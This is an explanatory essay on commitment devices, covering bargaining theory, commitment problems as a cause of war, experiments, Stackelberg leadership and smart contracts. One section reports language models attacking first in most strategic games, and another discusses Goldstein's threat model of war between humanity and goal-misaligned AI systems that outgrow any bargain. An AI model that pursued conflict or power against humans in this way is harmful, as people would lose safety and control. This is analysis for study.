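# Better commitment devices and the advantage of committing first

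## What is a commitment device, and what is it for?

A commitment device removes or penalises some of a party's own future options so that the party carries out a promise or threat it has made. Examples include a tenant's deposit, a signed contract, and a commander burning his own boats so that his army cannot retreat. Economists and political scientists have studied such devices since the 1950s, mostly in bargaining. Computer scientists now study them too, because software offers new ways to commit. For example, a program can hold money and pay it out on fixed conditions, and an AI agent can negotiate under rules that its owner cannot change halfway through.

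People want these devices for two conflicting reasons. A party that can bind itself can make a credible promise, which may save a deal that would otherwise fall through. It can also commit to a demand, leaving the other side to accept it or get nothing.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for. If they total more, both get nothing. A party's *disagreement outcome* is what it gets when there is no agreement, here zero for both. Demands of 70 and 60 are *incompatible demands* because they total more than 100. They produce a *bargaining failure*, meaning conflict or deadlock even though some agreement, such as 55 for A and 45 for B, would have left both better off.

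A party's *bargaining power* is the share of the gains from agreement that it can expect to obtain. If A can expect 60 of the 100 units, its bargaining power is 60 per cent. The gains are smaller when disagreement is worth something. Suppose deadlock leads to a fight over all 100 units, each side has an even chance of winning, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from the fight, so agreement adds only 20 units. A party with 60 per cent of the bargaining power can expect 12 of those 20, for a total of 40 + 12 = 52.

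The lecture slides *Commitment Problems* give the general version, in which two sides can fight or bargain over a prize worth V. Fighting costs each side c, and the first side wins with probability p. On average, fighting yields pV − c for the first side and (1 − p)V − c for the second, whereas a bargain could give them pV and (1 − p)V, saving each side c. This makes every costly strike, lawsuit or war somewhat puzzling. The slides list three possible explanations: overconfidence, a prize that cannot be divided, and commitment problems.

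A *commitment problem* exists when a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because at least one side cannot convince the other that it will keep its word. In the 100-unit case, suppose the units exist only if B first does work that costs B 30 units, after which A controls all 100. A promises to hand over 50. If A does so, A ends up with 50 and B with 20. But once B has done the work, A does better by keeping everything. B expects this and does no work, so both get nothing. A similar problem can start a war when one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

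Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the difficulty to timing. A promise or threat is often valuable to the person making it only because it influences what someone else does, so once the other person has acted, the first may have no reason to carry it out. B already understands A, so better information would not help. A third party would help a good deal by holding 50 of A's units and releasing them when B finishes the work. A's commitment would then be *credible*, meaning that B would have good reason to believe A will keep it.

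### The driver without a steering wheel

The other use of commitment is easiest to see in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 (some pride, say) and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses. If neither swerves, each loses 1,000. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so neither has a move that is always best.

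Now driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of B. B can either swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 1,000, so B swerves, and A is better off for having fewer options. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses this example to argue that AI assistants that are better at committing themselves are more likely to get favorable outcomes for the people they serve, potentially at the expense of others.

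The trick works only if B sees A throw out the wheel. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter any attack but delays announcing it for a few days. An attack comes before the announcement, so the machine goes off without having deterred anyone. B must also still be able to steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, although each did what would have been best against a driver who could still steer.

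The 100-unit game becomes Chicken if each party chooses either to insist on 70 or to be flexible. A flexible party takes whatever the other leaves, and two flexible parties split the units evenly.

| | B is flexible | B insists on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 70 |
| A insists on 70 | A 70, B 30 | A 0, B 0 |

A party that can commit first to insisting on 70 of the 100 units, and show the other party that it has, turns an even split into 70–30. The 100 units and both parties' disagreement outcomes stay the same.

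### Schelling's essay

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic statement of this logic. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him years earlier, in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory, and that he then spent five years seeing it in practice in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The essay takes up what Schelling called the "distributional" side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other, and sets aside the search for deals that are good for everyone. Schelling first argues that logic alone cannot determine the split. Both parties prefer any split of the 100 units to no deal, so at any proposed split at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. He proposed that a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom could settle the matter. As he put it,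 "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". Wealth, intelligence and skill in debate can hurt a negotiator, because the other side has a reason to wait when the negotiator is plainly able to give way.

In his first example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. Saying "I won't go higher" would achieve little, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. He would lose by buying at any price above $16,000, because his gain before the $5,000 penalty would be less than $4,000. He now has good reason to refuse a higher price, and the seller can take the offer or leave it.

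Schelling himself recognized a weakness in this arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. This kind of contract shifts the negotiation to the third party, and it works to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to give in.

The second example is a union that wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, its officials persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who comes back with much less must be incompetent. The officials have then given up their own authority to settle for less, and management faces a strike that they could not call off even if they wanted to. Schelling called this only a plausible purpose of such persuasion, and he admitted that an observer can seldom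 tell a calculated use of the tactic from an intuitive or accidental one. His cases show that the logic is coherent and that people behave as if they knew it, but they don't show how often the tactic works.

### Promises, threats and demands

A demand fixes what a party will accept, as in "70 or nothing". A threat attaches a harmful act to something the other side might do, and it needs a commitment device if the threatener would rather not carry it out when the time comes. Someone who makes a promise may later be tempted to withhold the promised benefit.

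The same device can back a promise, a threat or a demand. Suppose A owns 70 further units and leaves them with an agent who follows written instructions exactly. If the instructions are to pay B 50 when B finishes a piece of work, A has made a promise. If they are to spend the units on a ruinous lawsuit if B deals with a competitor, A has made a threat. If they are to destroy all 70 if A ever settles for less than 70 of the original 100, A has fixed a demand. The agent is equally reliable in each case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, calls the ability to commit "dual-use" for this reason.

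Whether a commitment is a promise or a threat also doesn't show whether its use is good or bad. According to the same survey, ransomware is more profitable if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment, so a believable promise can be part of an extortion. And many agreements rest on a threat to punish whoever breaks them. Schelling noted that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which gives them the power to make a promise, since nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued.

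He did find one structural difference that matters for design. A promise is a commitment *to* the other party, who can safely have the power to cancel it. A commitment behind a demand or a threat must be outside the other party's control, because the other party would cancel it at once. If B can always switch off a device, A can use it to reassure B but not to pressure B.

### What makes one device better than another

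Engineers and lawyers can improve a commitment device in several ways, each of which may help with promises, demands, or both.

Commitment devices differ most obviously in how certain they are to bind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change a party's incentives through a penalty, from "hard" ones, which remove an option. A soft device binds only if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the commitment. If A had staked 20 units on its demand for 70, B could have offered 60, and A would have accepted, forfeited the 20 and still been 40 ahead. The same is true of promises, since a penalty of 20 will not stop A from keeping 50 that it owes to B. A penalty of 70 would be large enough in both cases.

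Commitment devices also differ in how hard they are to revoke. B has little reason to rely on a promise that A can withdraw at will, or to fear a threat with a visible loophole. But a device that is hard to revoke is dangerous if a party commits itself by mistake or on false information. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leadership were out of action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats it as a warning as much as a deterrent, because there would have been little chance to stop the system once it was triggered. Schelling observed that when a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo it but disagree about how, because each way of backing out favours one of them.

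Speed and ease of verification matter because a commitment cannot influence the other side if they cannot check it. Older devices do poorly on this. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts leave cases out and cost money to enforce, while reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. Even programs that read each other's code are unreliable if someone can alter the code after the inspection. Newer devices may do better. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers a user who picks an AI agent with built-in restrictions that others can recognise, so they can rely on her cooperation without knowing anything about her character. Hostile strangers already use cryptographic devices, with stakes that *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) puts at between several million and billions of dollars. Quick verification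 can both help and hurt B. If A has already committed, B can avoid blindly making a conflicting commitment, but B also learns sooner, and with certainty, that the only choice left is 30 or nothing.

A device may also be able to express conditions. The simplest commitments are *unconditional*, such as A insisting on 70 whatever B does. A *conditional* commitment depends on what the other party does or has committed to, such as "I will take 50 if B takes 50". A well-meaning party can use conditions to make gentler commitments, but they would also let A commit to a finely graded schedule of punishments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent once threats can depend on complicated demands.

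Finally, commitment devices differ in how many parties have access to them. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are binding. If only some people belong to this culture, they have an advantage over everyone else, whose final offers are not binding. If everyone belongs and people bargain face to face, the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Wider access removes the advantage of the few, but it makes clashing commitments possible and may set off a *commitment race*, in which each party wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.

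### Saving agreements without shifting shares

To judge a device, then, we have to look separately at how often the parties agree and how they divide the gains. Suppose that in the 100-unit game without any device, A and B agree on a 50–50 split four times out of five and otherwise get nothing.

| Situation | Chance of agreement | Split when they agree | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
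| No device | 80% | 50–50 | 40 | 40 |
| Device that only prevents failure | 100% | 50–50 | 50 | 50 |
| A alone has a device and uses it mildly | 100% | 55–45 | 55 | 45 |
| A alone has a device and uses it fully | 100% | 70–30 | 70 | 30 |
| Both have a device and often clash | 50% | 70–30, either way round | 25 | 25 |

A device is *power-neutral* if it reduces bargaining failure without changing the shares the parties could expect. Only the device in the second row qualifies. In the third row, A's share grows, although B also gains, from 40 to 45, and so has no reason to object to the device as such. Counting only conflicts would miss the problem in the fourth row, where failure disappears and the total rises from 80 to 100, but B is worse off than when a fifth of negotiations failed.

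Some proposals address the second row directly. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) looks at AI negotiators whose owners give them an additional goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten them can target that goal instead and do less harm. Unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, a surrogate goal is meant to leave the other side no worse off. It is also meant to make a threat that goes wrong less destructive.

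A power-neutral device can be unfair, because it preserves any advantage a party already had. If A could expect 90 of the 100 units before the device was introduced, A can still expect 90 with it. Mutual consent also doesn't guarantee that a device is power-neutral, because someone has to decide what it will enforce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which is about deals between people and AI systems, observes that the parties bargain over a commitment device's terms with whatever power they have at the time.

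It is easy to invent a device for each row of the table, but harder to tell which rows real devices will resemble as they become more binding, quicker to check and more widely available. Better devices might mostly save agreements that would have failed, or they might mostly reward the party that uses them first.

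## When does the power to commit prevent a conflict?

The strongest case for commitment devices comes from war between states, where no court can enforce a deal between the two sides. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that rational leaders may fight a destructive war either because they hold private information they have reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot commit to a deal. An inability to commit can cause a war even when both sides agree about their chances of winning and fully understand each other's aims.

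### A war without any misunderstanding

Suppose two sides divide 100 units today and another 100 tomorrow. One side is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow. Each side loses 10 units by fighting, and whoever wins a war today keeps the units from both days.

War today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining side and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising side. To keep the peace, the rising side has to offer the declining side at least 150 over the two days. It can hand over all 100 of today's units. But tomorrow it could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side at most 40. Peace is then worth at most 140 to the declining side, so it attacks today.

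Now suppose the rising side can bind itself today to leave 60 units tomorrow, perhaps by giving a third party control of them.

| Outcome | Declining side | Rising side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Peace without a device, at best for the declining side | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 60 tomorrow | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both sides are now 10 units better off than in a war. The rising side would prefer the second row, but it cannot get it because the declining side would attack first.

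*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here that payoff grows from 30 to 60, a shift of 30, while the surplus is only 200 − (150 + 30) = 20. If the declining side still had a 0.4 chance of winning tomorrow, the shift would be 20 and peace could just match war. Peace could also just match war if fighting cost each side 15 instead of 10, since the surplus would then be 30. A commitment device therefore matters most when power shifts quickly relative to the cost of fighting. When power shifts slowly, the two sides may be able to adjust the division as they go.

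In Fearon's own model the bargaining goes on indefinitely, and the prize in each period is worth 1. The rising side wins a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ later, war costs the declining side c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much each period counts relative to the one before. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the left-hand side grows, so a declining side that cares more about the future is more willing to fight. This is the reverse of the familiar result that repeated dealings encourage cooperation. The declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

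Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, which would have let it press harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break it whatever its leaders intended in 1914. Fearon thinks this fear probably made German leaders readier to risk a war rather than causing the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

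A rising side that cannot make a believable promise may still be able to give away some of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way: a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack.

### Twenty units to fight over

The promise of 60 is one of many that would work. If the declining side receives all of today's units, it prefers peace to war whenever it can count on more than 50 tomorrow. The rising side prefers peace as long as it gives up less than 70. Any settlement worth between 150 and 170 to the declining side is therefore better than war for both sides. That leaves them 20 units to contest, which equals the combined cost of the war.

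No agreement was possible without the device, so the two sides had nothing to contest. With it, the rising side can make an irrevocable offer of 51 tomorrow, which the declining side will accept because it gets 151 in peace and only 150 in war. Or the declining side can move first and commit to attack unless it gets 69, which leaves its rival with 31 instead of the 30 it would get from war. If each side commits before seeing the other's commitment, they fight the war that the device could have prevented.

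The promise of 60 has a stronger claim to be power-neutral than the other settlements in this range. Powell treats war as a costly lottery and points out that both sides would prefer a free lottery with the same odds. A draw for all 200 units at today's odds would give the two sides 160 and 40 on average, as the promise of 60 does, and would differ from war only in removing the cost of fighting. But neither side has to accept this settlement, and each could do better by holding out for more.

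A threat can sometimes replace the promise. Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept growing demands. Suppose its chance of winning tomorrow is 0.45 and the rising side will make a final offer then. Without a commitment, the declining side would accept 35 tomorrow (0.45 × 100 − 10), for a total of 135, so it attacks today. If it can bind itself to fight tomorrow unless it is offered at least 52, the rising side will offer 52, because keeping 48 is better than the 45 it could expect from fighting. The declining side then gets a total of 152 and has no reason to attack today. This would fail in the original example because the rising side could expect 60 from a war tomorrow, and no threat would make it settle for less.

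### First strikes, indivisible prizes and strategic ground

Power can also shift because one side passes up the chance to attack. Suppose two equal sides share 100 units, war costs each of them 10, and whoever attacks by surprise wins everything with probability 0.7. A surprise attack is worth 70 − 10 = 60, so each side would need at least 60 units to leave the other alone, and 100 units can't cover both. Both would prefer a 50–50 split to an open war, which would leave each with an expected 50 − 10 = 40, but neither can trust the other to respect the split. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

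A device that ruled out surprise attacks would make the even split workable again. But Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 seem to have believed that striking first gave a very large advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks this advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle by shrinking the range of workable deals.

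Powell argues that fighting over a prize that cannot be divided is also a commitment problem. Suppose a holy site is worth 100 to each side, war costs each 10, and one side would win with probability 0.8. That side can expect 70 from fighting, and the other can expect 10. Drawing lots with the same odds would raise these to 80 and 20, but the loser of the draw may fight anyway. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves two litigants the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court.

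Sometimes the disputed prize would make whoever holds it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and that a believable promise to stop there might have prevented the war that followed. Such cases may be fairly unusual. When each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding without ever preferring to fight. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, war becomes certain only if a single concession would raise the other side's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

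### Preventive wars in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a game much like the two-period example. In each of 20 rounds, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens and then, if the declining player accepted, a share of another 10. The declining player could start a war at either stage. A war put all 20 tokens at stake and cost each player 5. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning at the first stage and a 30 per cent chance at the second.

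An immediate war was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could hand over at most 10 at the first stage and had little reason to offer anything at the second. Theory therefore predicts war every time. It predicts no war if the declining player's initial chance of winning is 70 per cent, because war is then worth only 9 tokens, or if the rising player's second offer is binding from the start.

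| Version of the game | First-stage wars | Rising player's average gain | Declining player's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Smaller power shift (70% initial chance) | 41.0% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Binding second offer | 44.3% | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Free chat before each round | 28.9% | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Same partner in all rounds | 37.4% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| War costs each player 9 | 26.8% | 5.8 | 9.0 |
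| War costs each player 1 | 71.8% | 4.8 | 13.7 |

Binding offers reduced war, but only by about 12 percentage points. One reason is that the rising players often offered too little. In 42.2 per cent of cases, their two offers totalled less than 11 tokens, and the declining players then fought 59.8 per cent of the time. When the offers totalled 11 or more, the declining players fought 31.8 per cent of the time. So a commitment device that could prevent war may still fail because people use it badly or because their opponents reject a reasonable deal.

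More surprisingly, the ability to commit did not raise the rising players' earnings above the baseline, and the declining players received the whole benefit. In theory, a rising player who can commit should offer exactly 11 tokens and keep 9.

Abbink and colleagues found fewer wars when players could chat than when they could make binding offers, which is hard to explain with a theory that treats unenforceable words as worthless. Players who could chat often settled on an even split of the 20 tokens, either 5 at each stage or all 10 at the first. But in the baseline game, where rising players could only announce a non-binding plan for their second offer, the announcement had no detectable effect. Chat may have helped players find a division that both considered fair, rather than making their promises more believable.

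Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the prediction that a longer future makes preventive war more likely. Pairs of players divided a prize repeatedly, and the rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 30 to 70 per cent after the first period. The chance that the game continued after each period was 30 per cent in the shorter version and 70 per cent in the longer one, and 36 people played each version. The theory predicted early fights only in the longer game. Once players had some experience, they rejected 51 per cent of first offers in the shorter game and 63 per cent in the longer one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The evidence is stronger among offers of at least half the prize, where the rates were 45 and 61 per cent. The high rate in the shorter game is again partly due to low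 offers, which averaged 63 per cent of the prize rather than the predicted 73.

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) directly compared the two causes of war, commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but adding private information when power was shifting made no significant difference. Together, the three studies support the claim that commitment problems cause conflict, although people fight much less often than theory predicts in some games and much more often in others.

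Chupilkin (2026) provides some related evidence from AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games in which each player chose in every period to attack or wait, and any attack ended the game. As with the gunslingers, attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome for a player, and mutual peace was better than mutual attack. With two players and an unknown number of periods, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. When the models knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

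Non-binding messages lowered the rate from 65 to 42.5 per cent. In one game GPT-5 tried to create its own commitment by publicly pledging never to attack without announcing it a round earlier, but nothing enforced the pledge. Chupilkin did not test binding commitments or shifts in power. The games therefore show that these models can fall into a first-strike problem and sometimes escape it by communicating, but not what they would do with a binding commitment device.

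### Conflict between AI systems and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this theory to future AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He expects commitment problems between such systems and humans to be especially severe. AI capabilities grow, sometimes suddenly, as developers add data and computing power, and systems that improve themselves could advance even faster. A bargain that reflects today's balance of power might soon be out of date, and a much stronger AI would have little reason to keep it.

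Humans would correspond to the declining side in the two-period example. The theory then implies that humans might attack first, even if the AI systems had no plan to attack and everyone knew it. As in that example, the temptation is stronger if AI power grows fast and weaker if a conflict would be very destructive. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would make the shift in power smaller and so reduce the need for a promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to states, arguing that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

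Goldstein describes another difficulty, which he calls missing focal points. Human armies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing cities or respecting a border, because each side had something similar to protect and could expect the other to recognise the rule. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory. He classes this as a commitment problem, but a perfect commitment device would not solve it, because the parties would still have to find a rule worth binding themselves to. Among other things, he suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, which might give the parties more in common.

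The argument depends on AI systems acting together as a party that can fight and bargain. Goldstein replies that they could build their own institutions, and that even loosely organised systems could fight something like a civil war. If they did neither, there would be no opposing party that could be held to a promise.

### What a binding promise cannot repair

The power to commit does not remove private information, so it does not always prevent war. In the two-period example, suppose that the rising side can bind itself perfectly but doesn't know whether war would cost the declining side 10 or 30. War is worth 150 to an opponent with low costs and 130 to one with high costs. Either would accept a binding settlement worth 150, which would leave the rising side with 50. A settlement worth 130 would leave it with 70, but an opponent with low costs would reject it and fight, leaving the rising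 side with 30. If the rising side thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its opponent has high costs, it expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 from the lower offer. That is more than 50, so it makes the lower offer and accepts a 20 per cent risk of war.

The declining side can't solve this by saying how much a conflict would harm it, because it would claim the harm was small in either case. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". More expensive signals, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but Fearon notes that they can also raise the risk of war.

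When two sides disagree about who would win a war, better verification would help more than stronger promises, though a side may have good reason to refuse it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Goldstein expects similar disagreements between humans and AI systems, whose capabilities are difficult to measure, and recommends investing in better measurement.

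Private information is a less convincing explanation for long wars. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years, fighters in an insurgency usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. The inability to commit may explain why such wars continue after the sides have corrected their original misjudgements.

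When the parties don't know each other's costs, a commitment can make matters worse, because a party that binds itself too early may rule out the only deal the other would accept. *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014) describes a laboratory test of a model in which two parties negotiate over contributions to a public good and each knows only its own costs. In the model, agreement is less likely when one party commits in advance.

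## What does the first to commit gain?

If only A can bind itself, and B sees what A has done before choosing, A insists on 70 in the 100-unit game and B settles for 30.

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of situation in 1934, using the example of a dominant firm whose rival sees its decision and then reacts. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one party (the *leader*) commits to the strategy that serves it best once it has allowed for the reaction of the other (the *follower*). If f(s) is the follower's best response to a strategy s, and u is the leader's payoff, the leader commits to a strategy s* for which

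u(s*, f(s*)) ≥ u(s, f(s)) for every s.

A leader that may also commit to nothing does at least as well by going first as it would without a commitment device. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) explain in *Game theory on the blockchain* that the leader can always choose an "empty" contract that leaves all its options open, and the game then continues as if the leader had no device.

This protection disappears if the leader has to commit to a definite action. Suppose A and B each show heads or tails, and A wins if the two match while B wins if they differ. If A must openly commit to heads, B shows tails and wins. But if A can commit to tossing a coin, B wins only half the time, as it would if both chose at once. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a general version of this result. Apart from complications over ties, a leader who can commit to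 any set of probabilities does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

### The coin game

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a simple example of what a leader can gain. Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or hand it to player 1. Player 1 can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both.

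| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 keeps the coin | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 hands over the coin | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 destroys both | −∞ | −∞ |

Without a commitment device, player 1 would never start the war, even if player 2 kept the coin. Player 2 knows this and keeps it. If player 1 has a device that automatically starts the war unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over and there is no war.

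The device moved the coin from Player 2 to Player 1, but the players still have only one coin between them. They were already at peace, so the device prevented no conflict, and it added a danger because a fault in it could now start a war. The threat was also more extreme than necessary, since Player 2 would give up the coin to avoid any certain loss bigger than the coin.

Player 1 makes the last move in this game but is still the leader, because what matters is who commits first.

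### Smart contracts as cuts in a game tree

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Once deployed, the program runs automatically, its owner cannot change it, and anyone can inspect it.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model such contracts with a game tree, in which every fork belongs to one player and every endpoint gives the payoffs. Deploying a contract means cutting off some of your own branches. The rest of the program doesn't matter, because the other players care only about which moves remain possible. The cut must leave some way to finish the game from every remaining fork, and if a player cannot tell two forks apart, the contract must make the same cut at both. In the coin game, player 1 cuts off the peaceful branch that follows player 2's decision to keep the coin.

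To predict the outcome, we add a fork at the start of the game, where the leader chooses among all possible cuts, and then work backwards from the tips of the game tree. With one contract, the result is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

If both players have contracts, the leader's contract can depend on the follower's. The leader can choose a different cut for each contract the follower might deploy, rather than a single cut. This produces a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's strategy. The leader can then punish the follower for deploying the wrong contract.

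The earlier example of unpaid work shows how much this can add. B spends 30 units on work that gives A control of 100, and payments are in whole units.

| Who can commit | What happens | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B expects no pay and does no work | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | B still expects no pay and does no work | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | A commits to paying 31 for the work | 69 | 1 |
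| B first, then A | B commits to working only if A has bound itself to pay 99 | 1 | 69 |

A commitment device is useless to B if A has none, because B can only commit to working or not working, and A would keep all 100 units either way. Once A can also make a binding promise, B can commit to refusing work unless A promises to hand over 99 units. A then has to choose between keeping 1 unit and getting nothing.

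In the last two rows, commitment gives the parties 70 units that they would otherwise have lost, and the leader takes 69 of them. The device solves the commitment problem in both rows, but who gets most of the gain depends on who commits first.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the same point with Britain's letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes secret orders to submarine commanders, to be opened if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an attack if the enemy knew about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent. If Britain could commit first, it could promise not to retaliate as long as the enemy made the same promise, and threaten to attack pre-emptively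 otherwise. The enemy would comply, and both sides' submarine crews could go home. Britain could also use its position to demand favours.

A third party can sometimes protect the follower, but only by committing early enough. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, A decides who will choose the outcome. B would choose between Y and Z, and C would choose between W and X. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

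- A: Z, Y, W, X
- B: Y, W, Z, X
- C: Y, X, W, Z

Without commitments, A lets B choose, and B picks Y. If A commits first and B second, A can threaten to let C choose unless B commits to Z. C would pick X, which is B's worst outcome, so B commits to Z and A gets its favourite. If C commits before both of them, it can prevent this by promising to pick W if A makes that threat. B prefers W to Z and would no longer commit to Z, so A has no reason to make the threat. C can't prevent this by committing last, because B has already had to respond to A, and if B has refused, C would rather pick X than keep a promise to pick W.

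Finding the best contract can be hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games with two contracts in which every player sees every move, but proved that the general problem is computationally infeasible. A leader in a complicated game may therefore gain less than it could in theory.

### Who else gains on a blockchain?

Theoretical studies of blockchains show that the other parties who commit sometimes share in the leader's gain and sometimes get nothing.

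*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies users who bid for space in the next batch, or "block", of transactions. Suppose three bidders compete for two places, and a place is worth 25 to bidder 1, 50 to bidder 2 and 75 to bidder 3. Each winner pays its own bid, and the bidders know one another's valuations. Normally bidders 2 and 3 each bid just over 25 and win.

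If bidder 3 commits first, it can offer the others a deal. If they bind themselves to bid almost nothing, bidder 3 will bid only slightly more, take one place and leave them to draw lots for the other. Otherwise, it will make its normal bid. Bidder 1 accepts because it would normally win nothing. Bidder 2 only slightly prefers the deal, but also accepts. A 50% chance of a free place worth 50 is as good as a certain place bought for 25, and the lottery costs it very slightly less.

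If bidder 1 commits first, it has to threaten the others by committing to bid just over 50 unless they cooperate, although a place is worth only 25 to it. That bid would push bidder 2 out and force bidder 3 to pay about 50, so both prefer the lottery.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Auctioneer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Bidder 3 commits first | 12.5 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 112.5 |
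| Bidder 1 commits first | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 0 | 87.5 |

When bidder 3 leads, no bidder loses and the auctioneer bears the whole loss. When bidder 1 leads, bidder 3 loses as well. Bidder 2 cannot profit from leading, because the most it can threaten is the bid it would have made anyway. In both cases, the combined payoff of the bidders and the auctioneer falls, because the lottery sometimes gives a place to someone who values it less. Landis and Schwartzbach instead emphasise the bidders' combined gain.

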